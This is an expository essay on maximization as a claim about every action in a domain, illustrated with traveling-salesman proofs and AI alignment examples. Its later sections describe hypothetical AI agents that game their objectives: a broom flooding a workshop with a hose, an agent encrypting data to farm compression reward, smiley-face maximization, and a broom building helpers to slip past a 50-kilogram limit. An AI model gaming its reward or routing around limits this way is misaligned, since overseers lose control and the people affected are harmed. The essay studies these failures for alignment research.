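# Maximization as a claim about every alternative action

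## What it means to call an action the best available

To maximize a quantity is to choose, from a set of possible actions, one for which the quantity is at least as high as for any other action in the set. Economists describe consumers and firms as maximizers. Engineers maximize when they plan delivery routes or divide a budget. Machine learning uses the same operation with the sign reversed, because training adjusts a model's parameters to make a measure of error as small as possible. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe the general method as relating a set of potential decisions to a goal to find the decision that performs best. One form of it, linear programming, became prominent during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union applied it to problems such as wood production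 and the allocation of air forces.

A maximization problem needs both a quantity to maximize and a set of alternatives to compare. Discussion of what can go wrong tends to focus on the quantity, but "best" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the set too. For example, the tallest building in Leeds is not the tallest in the world, though height is measured the same way in both cases.

### The statement inside argmax

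An action here is anything an agent can select: a single move, a whole delivery route, or a policy, which is a rule that fixes a move for every situation the agent might meet. The action domain A is the set of actions over which the chosen action is supposed to be best. The proxy score U is what the system maximizes. When outcomes are uncertain, U(a) is the expected score of action a, meaning the average score over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The true value V is what the designer wants. Designers maximize U because they can write it down or measure it, which they can seldom do for V, and they hope the two are close.

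Mathematicians write "argmax" for the action, or actions, at which a quantity is highest. (The plain "max" is the height itself.) To say that a is an argmax of U over A is to say that a belongs to A and that

∀b ∈ A: U(a) ≥ U(b).

The symbol ∀, the universal quantifier, means "for all". With a thousand actions in the domain, the statement amounts to 999 comparisons between a and the other actions, and it is false if any b has a higher score. Showing that nothing beats an action can therefore take far more work than finding a good one. The sign ≥ allows ties, so an argmax can contain several actions.

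In ordinary speech, people often leave the range of a "for all" unstated. A host who announces that everyone has arrived means all the invited guests. Similarly, someone who gives the instruction "Fill the cauldron" relies on an unspoken understanding of which methods count.

The instruction to fill a cauldron is the central example in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk by the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on the alignment of advanced AI. The example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water. In the talk's version, Mickey writes a program that assigns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, then searches "some set" A of available actions for one with a high expected score. The talk calls this step "sorta-argmax"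 because there may not be time to evaluate every action in A. The formula requires a set A, but Mickey's order doesn't indicate which actions it contains.

### Intended, searched and available actions

Calling a system a maximizer of U is not enough to predict anything it will do. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, a paper on the foundations of decision theory, points out that someone who knows exactly what a rational agent believes and wants cannot predict its action without also knowing which options it is comparing.

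A could be any of at least three sets. The intended domain contains the options the designer had in mind when writing the objective, which for Mickey are ways of carrying buckets. The searched domain contains the options the algorithm compares. The available domain contains everything the system can do, which for a capable broom might include opening a hydrant or diverting a stream through the workshop.

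Most of the literature on AI focuses on the danger that a system will search a wider domain than intended. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how this can happen. A programmer considers some set of policies, sees that the one with the highest U is also good by the standard of V, and concludes that a U-maximizer will adopt it. But the AI searches a wider set, which also contains a policy the programmer overlooked, with higher U and much lower V. The entry adds that the set can grow over time. A system under development may have few options, and the harmful one may not be among them, so it can behave well in testing and still choose badly later.

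The options an agent believes she has can also differ from the ones she actually has. Suppose, to adapt an example from Schwarz, that a traveller believes she can walk or take the bus, but the buses are on strike and a tram she has never heard of is running. Either the bus or the tram would be better than walking. However, she can't follow advice to take the bus, and advice to take the tram relies on a fact she doesn't know. Schwarz proposes that an agent must be able to bring about every option on her list. Without this condition, a person at a fork in the path could count as irrational for not flying, if flying had the highest expected utility.

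In applied work, the modeler decides which actions the optimization compares, often without saying so. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a regulator setting a fine. If the model represents the decision only as a dollar amount, the optimization cannot select a warning or a repeat inspection. They treat this restriction as a normative choice, made before any calculation starts.

"This is the best available action" can be a claim about any of the three domains. An algorithm that has compared every action in the domain it searched has established the claim for that domain. Extending the claim to everything the system could do requires further argument about the actions the algorithm never examined.

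### Four ways to fill a cauldron

A small example with invented numbers is enough to derive most of what follows. The cauldron has to be full by eight in the morning, and U is the probability that it is. V is based on Mickey's own score. The MIRI talk suggests some of what that score would contain: 1 for a full cauldron, −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, and much more. The table keeps only the cauldron and the flood, so V is the probability of a full cauldron minus ten times the probability of a flood.

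| Action | U (probability full) | Probability of flood | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry buckets and check the level | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Carry ten buckets without checking | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Put the cauldron outside and wait for rain | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Leave a hose running overnight | 0.99 | 0.95 | −8.51 |

Without the hose, carrying buckets and checking the level is best by both U and V. The proxy looks well chosen, since it even ranks the three methods correctly. Once the hose is in the domain, it scores highest on U, with a gain of 0.02, but V falls by 9.48. The small margin in U makes no difference, because an argmax depends only on which score is higher. This is why the talk describes "fill one cauldron" as an open-ended goal, even though it looks modest. A broom that is already 99.9% sure of success and has resources to spare still has a reason to use them.

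Enlarging A cannot lower the maximum of U, because the larger set still contains the action that scored highest before. Here the maximum rises from 0.97 to 0.99.

Nothing follows about V. Adding a hose with a float valve that shuts off the water at the brim, with U at 0.995 and no chance of a flood, raises both scores. A wider domain often lets a system find something better than its designer thought of. But there is reason to expect trouble from a score that leaves things out. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom the talk quotes, observes that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, the optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. U does not include hours of running water, so the maximizer will set them to whatever value makes a full cauldron slightly more likely.

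In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved theorems about this dependence on the domain. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" relative to a set of policies if the two rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares equally about all three. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it doesn't reverse the true order of any two of the robot's eight possible cleaning plans.

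Their general results depend on the size of the set of policies. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, some proxy is safe in this sense without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, no such proxy exists. The cauldron shows why randomizing matters. Among the three methods without the hose, U and V agree on every pair. Suppose the broom now chooses at random, carrying checked buckets with probability 0.8 and waiting for rain otherwise. This gamble scores 0.856 on both U and V. Ten unchecked buckets score 0.90 on U and 0.70 on V, so the gamble is worse by U and better by V. The proxy is therefore no longer safe by this definition, even though the only additions to the domain are mixtures of the old acts.

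The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts any reversal anywhere in the set, even when, as in the dice example, the action that maximizes U is still the harmless bucket-carrying. Calling a proxy hackable means that some improvement in it could do harm, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that a given system will find that improvement.

Narrowing the domain can change the result only by removing a winner. An action that scores at least as high as everything in a large set also scores at least as high as everything in any part of that set, so it wins in any smaller set that still includes it. The economist Amartya Sen named this condition property alpha. For example, the world's highest mountain is in Asia, so it is also Asia's highest mountain. Likewise, the hose stays in first place if the rain method, the unchecked buckets, or both are removed from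 the list.

When a problem is too hard to solve directly, operations researchers often solve a "relaxation" of it. Laufer and colleagues define a relaxation partly by its feasible set, which contains every decision that the original problem permits and possibly more. Suppose the relaxation keeps the same objective. If its best decision satisfies the original restrictions, property alpha guarantees that this decision is also best in the original problem. If it does not, the researchers have learned only a limit on how good the original problem's best decision can be.

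Property alpha presupposes that an action's score does not change when the menu changes. People's choices do not always meet this condition. A guest may take one of two remaining slices of cake but politely decline when only one is left, although that slice was available both times. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) gives two reasons why the act of choice matters to a theory of maximization, one of which is that preferences can be sensitive to the process of choosing. The condition always holds when U scores each action separately, as in the table.

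When the winning action is removed, the runner-up takes its place, so whether the removal helps depends on what the runner-up is. In the table it is the checked buckets, so deleting the hose solves the problem completely, but only because the table has just four rows. A realistic domain would also contain a hose that runs until five in the morning, with a U of 0.989, say, and a flood probability of 0.93, for a V of about −8.3. If the overnight hose were deleted, this one would win. The next option down the ranking is often a close relative of the one just excluded and no better by the designer's standard, a pattern Arbital calls "nearest unblocked strategy".

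### Best and maximal

All of this assumed that any two actions can be compared, which a numerical score guarantees. Many real comparisons have no such score. Suppose Mickey cares about both the chance of a full cauldron and the hours of work, but has no idea how to weigh one against the other. Checked buckets give a 0.97 chance of a full cauldron for three hours of work, unchecked buckets give 0.90 for two hours, and rain gives 0.40 for none. Between any two of these methods, the one with the better chance also takes more work, so neither is better overall.

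Sen separates two things that "maximizing" might mean in such a case. A best action is at least as good as every other action in A, while a maximal action is one to which no other action in A is superior. Mickey has no best method, since none of the three is at least as good as the others, but all three are maximal. A fourth method that took four hours for the same 0.97 would not be maximal, because checked buckets are superior to it. When every pair of actions is comparable, the best actions and the maximal actions are the same.

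Both are claims about every member of A. For a maximal action the claim is

∀b ∈ A: b is not better than a,

which demands less of each comparison, because "neither is better, and they are not equal either" is an acceptable result. The weaker notion has a practical use. Sen's other reason why the act of choice matters is what he calls decisional inescapability: a choice may have to be made whether or not the judging is finished. An agent who refused to move without a best option could be stuck indefinitely. One who settles for a maximal option can act, though with a more modest claim about the action chosen.

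### Domains with no best action

A finite set of actions with numerical scores always has a highest-scoring one, but an infinite set may not. *The Number Choosing Game*, a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong, gives about the simplest example, in which a player names any finite number and receives that much utility. Naming x + 1 would always have been better than naming x, so no action a satisfies "for all b in A, U(a) ≥ U(b)", and the argmax is empty.

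There may be no best action even when the prize is limited. In the post's second version, the player may name any number below 100. Every choice still loses to a larger one, as 99 loses to 99.9 and 99.9 to 99.99. The same can happen with the cauldron. Suppose the broom can check the level any number of times, n, and the probability of success is 1 − 0.03/n. One check gives 0.97, two give 0.985 and ten give 0.997. The score can never exceed 1, but another check always raises it, so no number of checks is best.

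A commenter on the post objected that none of this is strange, since linear programming software routinely returns one of three results: an optimum, a report that no solution meets the constraints, or a report that the objective has no upper limit. On this view, "unbounded" is the correct and complete answer to the number game. That reply is sound if the task is to solve a problem, but it is less helpful to the player, who still has to name a number.

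Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, accept that when no option is best, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. They imagine God offering someone any finite lifespan. If the total value of a life approaches a ceiling as years are added, one can at least advise asking for a very large number of years, which comes close to the ceiling. If each year is worth as much as the last, one can't give even that advice unless someone stipulates a threshold. One can still rank the options, and asking for two years is more rational than asking for one.

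An argument can also go wrong by assuming, without saying so, that a best action exists. Suppose Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take any finite number of them without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from the Garden, which is the outcome she most wants to avoid. Satan has her consider piece 1. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she gets more apple by taking this one, and taking it cannot change whether her total is finite. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled. The reasoning would have been valid in a finite case. If green trousers improve every outfit a person could put together, then the best outfit includes them, since any outfit without them could be improved. But that proof relies on there being a best outfit, and Eve has no best selection of pieces, because adding one more piece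 improves any finite selection.

In practice, something usually restores a maximum. Naming a longer number takes time, checking a cauldron an eleventh time takes effort, and a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. Each of these changes the available actions or their scores, and the best action then depends on the change. For example, the best number below 100 is 99.9 if the player may use one decimal place and 99.99 if the player may use two.

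### Excluding an action and penalizing it

An engineer can stop the broom from using the hose by removing the hose from the domain, or by leaving it in and lowering its score. Formally, the first method is a special case of the second. Let S be the set of permitted actions within A, and define a new score U′ that equals U for every action in S and minus infinity for every other action in A. As long as S is not empty, the actions that maximize U′ over A are exactly those that maximize U over S. Two engineers may therefore make the same change, with one describing it as fixing the domain and the other as fixing the objective.

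The equivalence is only partial. Excluding actions leaves the rest in their old order, while rescoring can reorder them or make an action less attractive without ruling it out. Laufer and colleagues note that modelers face this choice whenever they want an optimization to respect a value such as fairness, which they can add as a constraint on the permitted decisions or as a term in the objective. A term in the objective can be outweighed by the other terms. If Mickey subtracts c times the probability of a flood from U, the hose falls behind the checked buckets once c exceeds about 0.021. A penalty just above that is enough because the hose leads by only 0.02, but it would be too small if the lead were 0.2.

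An infinite penalty on a listed action just excludes it, but an infinite penalty on an outcome can make every action score the same. Suppose the penalty is on floods. Ten unchecked buckets carry a 2% risk of a flood, so they score minus infinity, as the hose does. In a real workshop the checked buckets would carry some risk too, perhaps one in a million, and so would waiting for rain. Every action then ties at minus infinity, and since ties count, every action is an argmax, including the hose.

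In machine learning, the two methods also differ in what the system learns. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. In a common version, a neural network assigns each action a number called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities of choosing each action. Engineers exclude an action by "masking" it, which means setting its logit to minus infinity or, in practice, to a very large negative number. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) gives an example with three equally likely actions, in which masking one changes the probabilities from a third each to a half, a half and zero.

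Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed that masking both rescales the probabilities and makes the gradient for the masked logit zero. The gradient gives the direction in which training adjusts each number. Suppose the system again has three equally likely actions, tries action 1, and does one unit worse than expected. Without a mask, the update lowers the logit of action 1 in proportion to 2/3 and raises the other two in proportion to 1/3 each, which makes action 3 more likely even though it is unwanted. With action 3 masked, the adjustments are −1/2, +1/2 and 0.

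With a penalty, the system has to try the penalized action, perhaps many times, before its probability falls. Those trials are harmless in a simulator but expensive in a workshop. Masking avoids them, but the network learns nothing about the action it rules out. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), on assigning jobs to factory machines, explains that training lowers the logit of a permitted action that turns out badly, while no gradient reaches a forbidden one. If someone later runs the same network without the mask, masking will not have taught it to avoid the forbidden action.

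The two methods also require the designer to know different things. To exclude an action, the designer must either recognize it in advance or permit only actions already approved. Arbital contrasts searching the widest possible space minus some blacklisted parts with drawing a conservative boundary around approved policies. With a blacklist, any action that nobody thought of stays in the domain, while a whitelist excludes all such actions, including good ones like the float valve. A penalty on outcomes needs no list of actions, but it does need a way to detect the outcome, such as a water sensor on the workshop floor. It fails if the domain contains a way to flood the floor while keeping the sensor dry.

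## The traveling salesman: proving that no alternative is better

The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to its start. Unlike Mickey's order, it leaves nothing to interpretation. The quantity is the length of the route, and the action domain contains every order in which the salesman could visit the cities, so no overlooked action, like the hose, can turn up later. Since shorter is better, U is minus the length, and an argmax is a shortest tour. It can still take years of computing to prove that no tour is shorter than a given one, which the words "for all" require.

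### Refuting and confirming

A critic can refute the claim that a tour is the shortest by producing a shorter one, which anyone can check by adding up the distances. Confirming the claim requires ruling out every other tour. The University of Waterloo's computation log *IDA8197* records both a refutation and a proof for a problem with 8,197 cities. In June 2002, the best of ten runs of a search program gave a tour of length 22,339. In February 2003, Hung Dinh Nguyen found one of length 22,338, with a running time of about four and a half hours, so the first was not the shortest. Nguyen's tour was optimal, but nobody proved it until April 2017. The final search took only 23 hours on one processor core, so the 14-year wait doesn't reflect the amount of work involved.

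With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 tours, because the starting city makes no difference and each tour has the same length in reverse. Here (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Ten cities give 181,440 tours and twenty give 60,822,550,204,416,000. A computer that measured a billion tours a second would take less than a thousandth of a second for ten cities, nearly two years for twenty and about 140 trillion years for thirty.

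The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to solve the problem for 22 cities. It replies that such figures assume the computer must check the tours one by one. Proving a claim about every member of a set doesn't require checking each one. For example, no even number above 2 is prime, because 2 divides them all.

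In 1962, Richard Bellman and, separately, Michael Held and Richard Karp published an algorithm that rules out many tours at once. Suppose two partial routes start in the same city, pass through the same set of other cities and end in the same place. Any way of completing the tour adds the same distance to both. The longer route therefore cannot be part of a shortest tour, and the algorithm discards it and every tour that begins with it. For twenty cities this takes a few hundred million steps instead of 61 quadrillion, but the number of steps still roughly doubles with each added city. *Optimal chain density, entropy, and space-time tradeoffs for the TSP* (2026) reports that the algorithm remains the fastest exact method for the worst case.

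### Best among neighbors

Most practical methods compare far fewer tours. One of the simplest, 2-opt, removes two links from a tour, which leaves two pieces, and reconnects them the other way round. If the result is shorter, 2-opt keeps it and tries again. It stops when no such swap helps. Here is a case with five cities and invented distances:

| Links | Length of each |
|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | 3 |
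| A–D, B–E, C–E | 5 |
| B–C, D–E, E–A | 6 |
| A–C, B–D | 8 |

The tour A–B–C–D–E–A has length 24. Of the five possible swaps, four give a tour of length 25 and one gives 34. None shortens the tour, so 2-opt stops at 24. But A–B–E–C–D–A has length 21. Reaching it in one move requires replacing three links.

If N(a) is the set of tours one swap away from a, then 2-opt has established that

∀b ∈ N(a): length(a) ≤ length(b).

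This is still a "for all" statement, but over a much smaller set. With twenty cities, N(a) contains 170 of the 61 quadrillion tours. The set also depends on where the search ended. Two runs from different starting tours can end at tours of different lengths, and a statement of this form can be true of both. An algorithm that also tries three-link swaps would find a shorter tour here, but larger problems have tours that no three-link swap improves either.

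The gradient methods that train neural networks make a similarly local comparison, because the gradient reflects only the effect of very small changes in the parameters. When it is zero, no tiny change helps, to a first approximation. Nearby parameters might still be better, since the gradient is also zero at a saddle point, where the error falls in some directions and rises in others. A zero gradient gives no evidence about distant settings of the parameters. Engineers often stop training well before the gradient reaches zero, because the budget has run out or the model is good enough.

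### Turning a bound into a certificate

In the five-city example, we can prove that 21 is the minimum without listing all twelve possible tours. Every tour has five links, and the five shortest links in the table add up to 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21. No tour can therefore be shorter than 21, and one tour has exactly that length.

A lower bound is a number that no tour's length can be less than. If a known tour's length equals a lower bound, that tour is optimal. Simple bounds are usually less than the length of the shortest tour, because the shortest links seldom form a tour. Exact methods use linear programming to get higher bounds, and a second small example is enough to show the steps.

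Three shops, P, Q and R, stand on the north bank of a river, and three more, X, Y and Z, stand on the south bank. Walking between any two shops on the same bank takes 2 minutes. Footbridges join P to X, Q to Y and R to Z, and crossing one takes 1 minute. Any other trip across the river takes 3 minutes, because it includes both a bridge and a walk along the bank. The tour P–Q–R–Z–Y–X–P takes 10 minutes. Do any of the other 59 tours take less time?

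The first step is to widen the domain by letting each link take any value from 0 to 1 in a linear program, rather than only 0 or 1. The values of the links at each shop must add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. For any group of shops that leaves some out, the values of the links between the group and the rest must add up to at least 2, which rules out separate loops. Every tour satisfies these rules, with a 1 for each link it uses and a 0 for the others, so the program is a relaxation of the original problem and its minimum cannot be higher than the length of the shortest tour.

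Here the linear program's solution uses all three bridges in full and half of each of the six walks along the banks, for a total of 3 + 6 = 9 minutes. A real tour can't include half a link, but 9 minutes is still a valid lower bound.

Checking the bound doesn't require solving the linear program again. If all six links of a tour took 2 minutes, the tour would take 12. Each bridge saves a minute and each of the 3-minute crossings adds one, so

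time = 12 − (bridges) + (longer crossings).

There are only three bridges, so the time is at least 9. Linear programming software gives this kind of argument as a "dual solution", a list of weights on the rules from which anyone can work out the bound by arithmetic.

The bound of 9 does not rule out a 9-minute tour. The next step, branching, splits the tours into groups and bounds each group separately. A round trip crosses the river an even number of times, so every tour crosses either exactly twice or at least four times. A tour with two crossings uses at most two bridges and takes at least 12 − 2 = 10 minutes. There are only three bridges, so a tour with four or more crossings includes at least one longer crossing and takes at least 12 − 3 + 1 = 10 minutes. Both groups have a bound of 10, so the 10-minute tour is optimal.

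In a larger problem, the algorithm would keep splitting any group whose bound was still too low. It can also tighten the bounds with "cutting planes", which are extra rules that every tour satisfies but the current fractional solution doesn't. The finished certificate consists of the tour, the tree of splits and a dual solution for each final group. Someone checking it has to confirm that the rules hold for all tours, that the groups together include every tour, and that each bound is correct, but they don't need to know how the search found any of this.

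### 85,900 cities and 81,998 bars

George Dantzig, Delbert Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used this approach in 1954 for a tour of 49 cities in the United States, and their proof was short enough to check by hand. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) gives a proof for the largest problem in a standard test collection. Keld Helsgaun's program LKH, which searches for shorter tours but doesn't prove that none exist, had already found a tour of length 142,382,641. Concorde, an exact solver, took more than 136 years of processor time to prove that no tour was shorter.

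Before any branching, the linear program's lower bound was about 142,381,678, within 0.001% of the tour's length. Much of the remaining work went into closing the 963-unit gap. Concorde split the tours, as in the river example, into those that cross the boundary of some group of cities exactly twice and those that cross it at least four times. Every final set of tours had a lower bound above 142,382,640. Since all distances are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641.

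Few people could repeat a 136-year computation, so the team released a 32-megabyte file and a 6,646-line program to check it. The check took about 569 hours on one machine. Verifying the bounds for the final groups took only 70 seconds. Almost all the remaining time was spent confirming that 826 unusual rules hold for every tour, which meant solving many smaller traveling salesman problems.

The tour of Korean bars has a better record of how long each part took. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun received the table of walking times on December 10, 2024, and found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour. The next day, merging 47 LKH tours produced one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days of walking. By December 14, three independent runs had reached the same length. This made the team confident that the tour was very close to optimal, but runs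 of the same program could all miss the same improvement. The proof, finished in March 2025, took about 44 years of processor time and left the tour unchanged. Starting with a good tour made the proof easier, because Concorde could discard any group of tours whose bound was too high for it to contain a better one.

The result is exact for the problem the team posed. The police database listed 90,680 bars, but as the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Data* explains, some shared the same coordinates, perhaps because they were on different floors of one building. The team had no easy way to measure walking times between floors, so it kept one bar from each such cluster. The walking times came from routing software, so if the map lacks an alley that saves a minute, the proof is still valid, but a real walker might be able to find a faster route.

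A lower bound is useful even when it falls short of the length of the best tour found. For the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, a problem with about 1.9 million places, Concorde's lower bound guarantees that Helsgaun's tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest. This is also a claim about every tour, though weaker than a proof that none is shorter. Solving a problem with 85,900 cities does not mean that every smaller problem is manageable. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs problems for which both Concorde's solving time and the number of rules an exact method needs to rule out separate loops grow exponentially with the number of cities.

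In October 2026, OpenAI published a method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, down from about n^2.37. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved that no recombination of the method's ingredients could do better. Ruling out every other method took a separate proof about all algorithms, which OpenAI released in November. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) notes that this proof fixes the exponent at exactly 9/4.

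### Optimizers that stop without a proof

Most optimizers in everyday use never prove that no alternative is better than the one they return. A delivery company has little reason to spend a month of computing on the last 0.05% of a route that traffic will disrupt that morning. Its software can stop when time runs out and return the best route found so far.

Other systems do establish that no alternative is better, but only within a narrower set of alternatives than their users might suppose. A language model set to choose the most likely next word at each step compares every word in its vocabulary, so each choice is a true argmax over words, but the whole sentence may not be the most likely one. Suppose the first word is "The" with probability 0.6 or "A" with probability 0.4, and the most likely continuation has probability 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". The model starts with "The" and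 produces a sentence with probability 0.30, although one starting with "A" has probability 0.36.

The word "argmax" in a system's description is therefore weak evidence about what the system will do. It usually names the goal of the search, and the resulting action may be far from the best in the available domain, or even in the searched one. However, a system may find the best action without proving that it is the best. LKH found a shortest tour of the Korean bars within about a day, but it didn't prove that no other tour was shorter. The University of Waterloo puts the number of possible tours at roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. Likewise, the broom can flood Mickey's workshop without finding an optimum. It only has to discover that the hose outscores the buckets, and finding one better option is easier than proving that none exists.

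## Schmidhuber's compression goal: options the designer did not consider

A traveling salesman problem defines every possible tour in advance, but the designer of an agent that acts in the world has to imagine what the agent might do. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber presented a quantity that he expected an agent to maximize by doing science and making art. During the questions afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described a device that would score higher without producing any science or art.

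### A reward for learning to compress

Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which a computer can rebuild it. Storing a string of a million ones digit by digit takes a million bits, while the instruction "print a million ones" takes 160 bits as plain text. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) treats compression as a form of understanding. For example, Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that shortens the record of many falling apples. Einstein's theory shortens the record further by explaining observations that deviate from Newton's predictions.

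Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should store everything it observes, keep looking for better ways to compress the record, and receive an internal reward for the bits it saves. If h is the history so far and C(p, h) is the number of bits that compression program p needs to store it, then replacing p with a better program q earns

C(p, h) − C(q, h).

Both terms refer to the same history, so new data brings no reward unless the agent learns to compress it better. An agent in a dark room can already store its observations in a few bits and has nothing left to improve. An agent in front of a screen of white noise is constantly surprised, but it can't improve either because there is no pattern to learn. To get the reward, an agent has to look for data with a regularity that it hasn't found yet but can find.

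On this account, a listener tires of a song after hearing it ten times in a row, and gets little from music too unfamiliar to follow. Scientists design experiments that might reveal a new law, and artists and comedians combine familiar things in ways that expose unnoticed patterns. Schmidhuber regards science, art and jokes as by-products of the same drive.

### The encrypted stream

In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky recalls answering Schmidhuber that the agent could build something that encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros and later shows the agent the key.

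Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a 256-bit key. The result looks random, so an agent without the key needs about a million bits to store it. Then the device displays the key. The agent can now replace the million bits with a decryption program, the key and an instruction to print a million ones, which might take 10,000 bits. It earns a reward of about 990,000, and the device can start again with a new key. Schmidhuber had dismissed both random-looking data, such as white noise, and predictable data, such as a dark room, as boring, but the agent earns this reward when its data goes from the first kind to the second.

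Hardly anything could earn more reward than this. An agent can't save a bit that never arrived, so its total reward can't exceed the amount of data its sensors take in, provided that it never uses more bits than raw storage would. Schmidhuber estimates that the brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second. At that rate, 8.64 billion bits arrive in a day, and a device that fills the whole channel with encrypted ones turns nearly all of them into reward. Discovering a new law of physics saves only the bits that the agent can predict with the law but couldn't predict before.

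The trick depends on the agent having limited computing power. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, analyzes a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk, in which a pseudorandom number generator expands an n-bit seed into 2n bits that look random. Learning the seed saves about n bits. But if only the length of a program counts, the agent could have stored, without seeing the seed, a short program that tries every seed until one reproduces the opening of the sequence. Learning the seed would then save almost nothing, even though that program might run for longer than the age of the universe. But as Looks points out, Schmidhuber intended the reward for agents with limited computing power, which can't try every seed, and the objection holds for them.

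How serious the objection is depends on what Schmidhuber was claiming. According to Arbital, he proposed compression gain as the best and most moral goal for an AI. In his 2008 paper, he makes a more modest claim, presenting curiosity as an aid to agents whose real goal is usually some external task. He sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm. A New Atlantis report written during the talk (2009) describes the dark room, the music and the drawing of caricatures, but mentions no moral claim. An agent with an external task might waste some time on the encrypting device, but an agent whose only goal was compression progress would have no reason to do anything else.

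### One argmax for the designer and another for the machine

Yudkowsky's formalization of the mistake uses two sets of policies. Π_N is the intended domain and Π_M is the larger searched domain. E[U | π] is the expected proxy score if the agent follows policy π. The problem arises when

argmax over π ∈ Π_N of E[U | π] = π₁

argmax over π ∈ Π_M of E[U | π] = π₀

E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁],

where ≪ means "is much less than". For Schmidhuber, π₁ is to do art and science and π₀ is to build the encrypting device.

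The two argmax statements are consistent because each makes a claim about every policy in a different set. Schmidhuber could have ranked every policy on his list correctly and still been wrong about what the machine would do. By property alpha, π₀ must be missing from his list, since otherwise it would have ranked first there too.

The inequality about V doesn't follow from the other two lines, because a winning policy that the designer overlooked can be an improvement, like the hose with the float valve. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to expect the overlooked policy to be bad.

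One reason is that designers don't list policies at random. He suggests that people look for policies they find normal and attractive, and that Schmidhuber missed the encrypting device because it is neither. Suppose 1,000 policies score well on a proxy and only ten of them are good by V. A designer who thinks of good policies first might list five, find that all five are good, and conclude that the proxy is safe. That result reflects how the designer thinks of policies and provides almost no evidence about the other 995.

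Testing has the same weakness when a system gains options later. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from one barrel and then reaching into another, which may contain colors the first did not.

### Why the winner tends to be extreme

The encrypting device is extreme as well as unexpected, since the best version of it crowds everything else out of the agent's senses. Yudkowsky conjectures in *Edge instantiation* that most goals people might write down or teach likewise have their maximum at an edge of the set of possible solutions, where it looks bizarre to the person who chose the goal.

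Yudkowsky's main example is a proposal by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, to train an AI to recognize smiling people and then have it make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fill space with microscopic smiley faces, because a fixed amount of matter makes the most faces when each is as small as possible. He argues that the main problem is maximization rather than vague wording. An agent that picked at random from everything resembling a smile might well pick an ordinary one, but an agent that maximizes the number of smiles is systematically driven to the smallest.

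Suppose an agent maximizes a score U by dividing 100 units of effort between people's safety, x, and their freedom, y. If U = x, it spends all 100 on safety. If the designer changes the score to U = x + 0.1y, the agent still spends nothing on freedom, because a unit of effort adds ten times as much to U when spent on safety.

If returns diminish, the maximum need not be at an edge. With U = √x + √y, it is an even split. But with U = √x + 0.1√y, freedom gets only about one unit in 100. A score can therefore include everything the designer cares about, have no maximum at an edge, and still produce a nearly extreme result because one weight is much too low.

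Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis that depends on two assumptions. The first is that human values are too complex to write down in full. If they weren't, a designer could maximize V itself, and the extreme solution would be the desired one. The second is that an agent doesn't come to share those values merely by becoming more capable.

### Patching the cauldron

Designers who hear about a bad maximum often propose to rule it out. Yudkowsky tests this on a version of the cauldron story in which U rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. Mickey foresees a flood and forbids the broom to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. Four ten-liter buckets hold 40 kilograms of water, so the limit permits the intended method. But the broom can build a helper while moving less than 50 kilograms. The limit doesn't apply to the helper, which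 builds more helpers, and together they flood the workshop. Turning on a hose would also get around the limit, because the broom would move only the tap and the hose.

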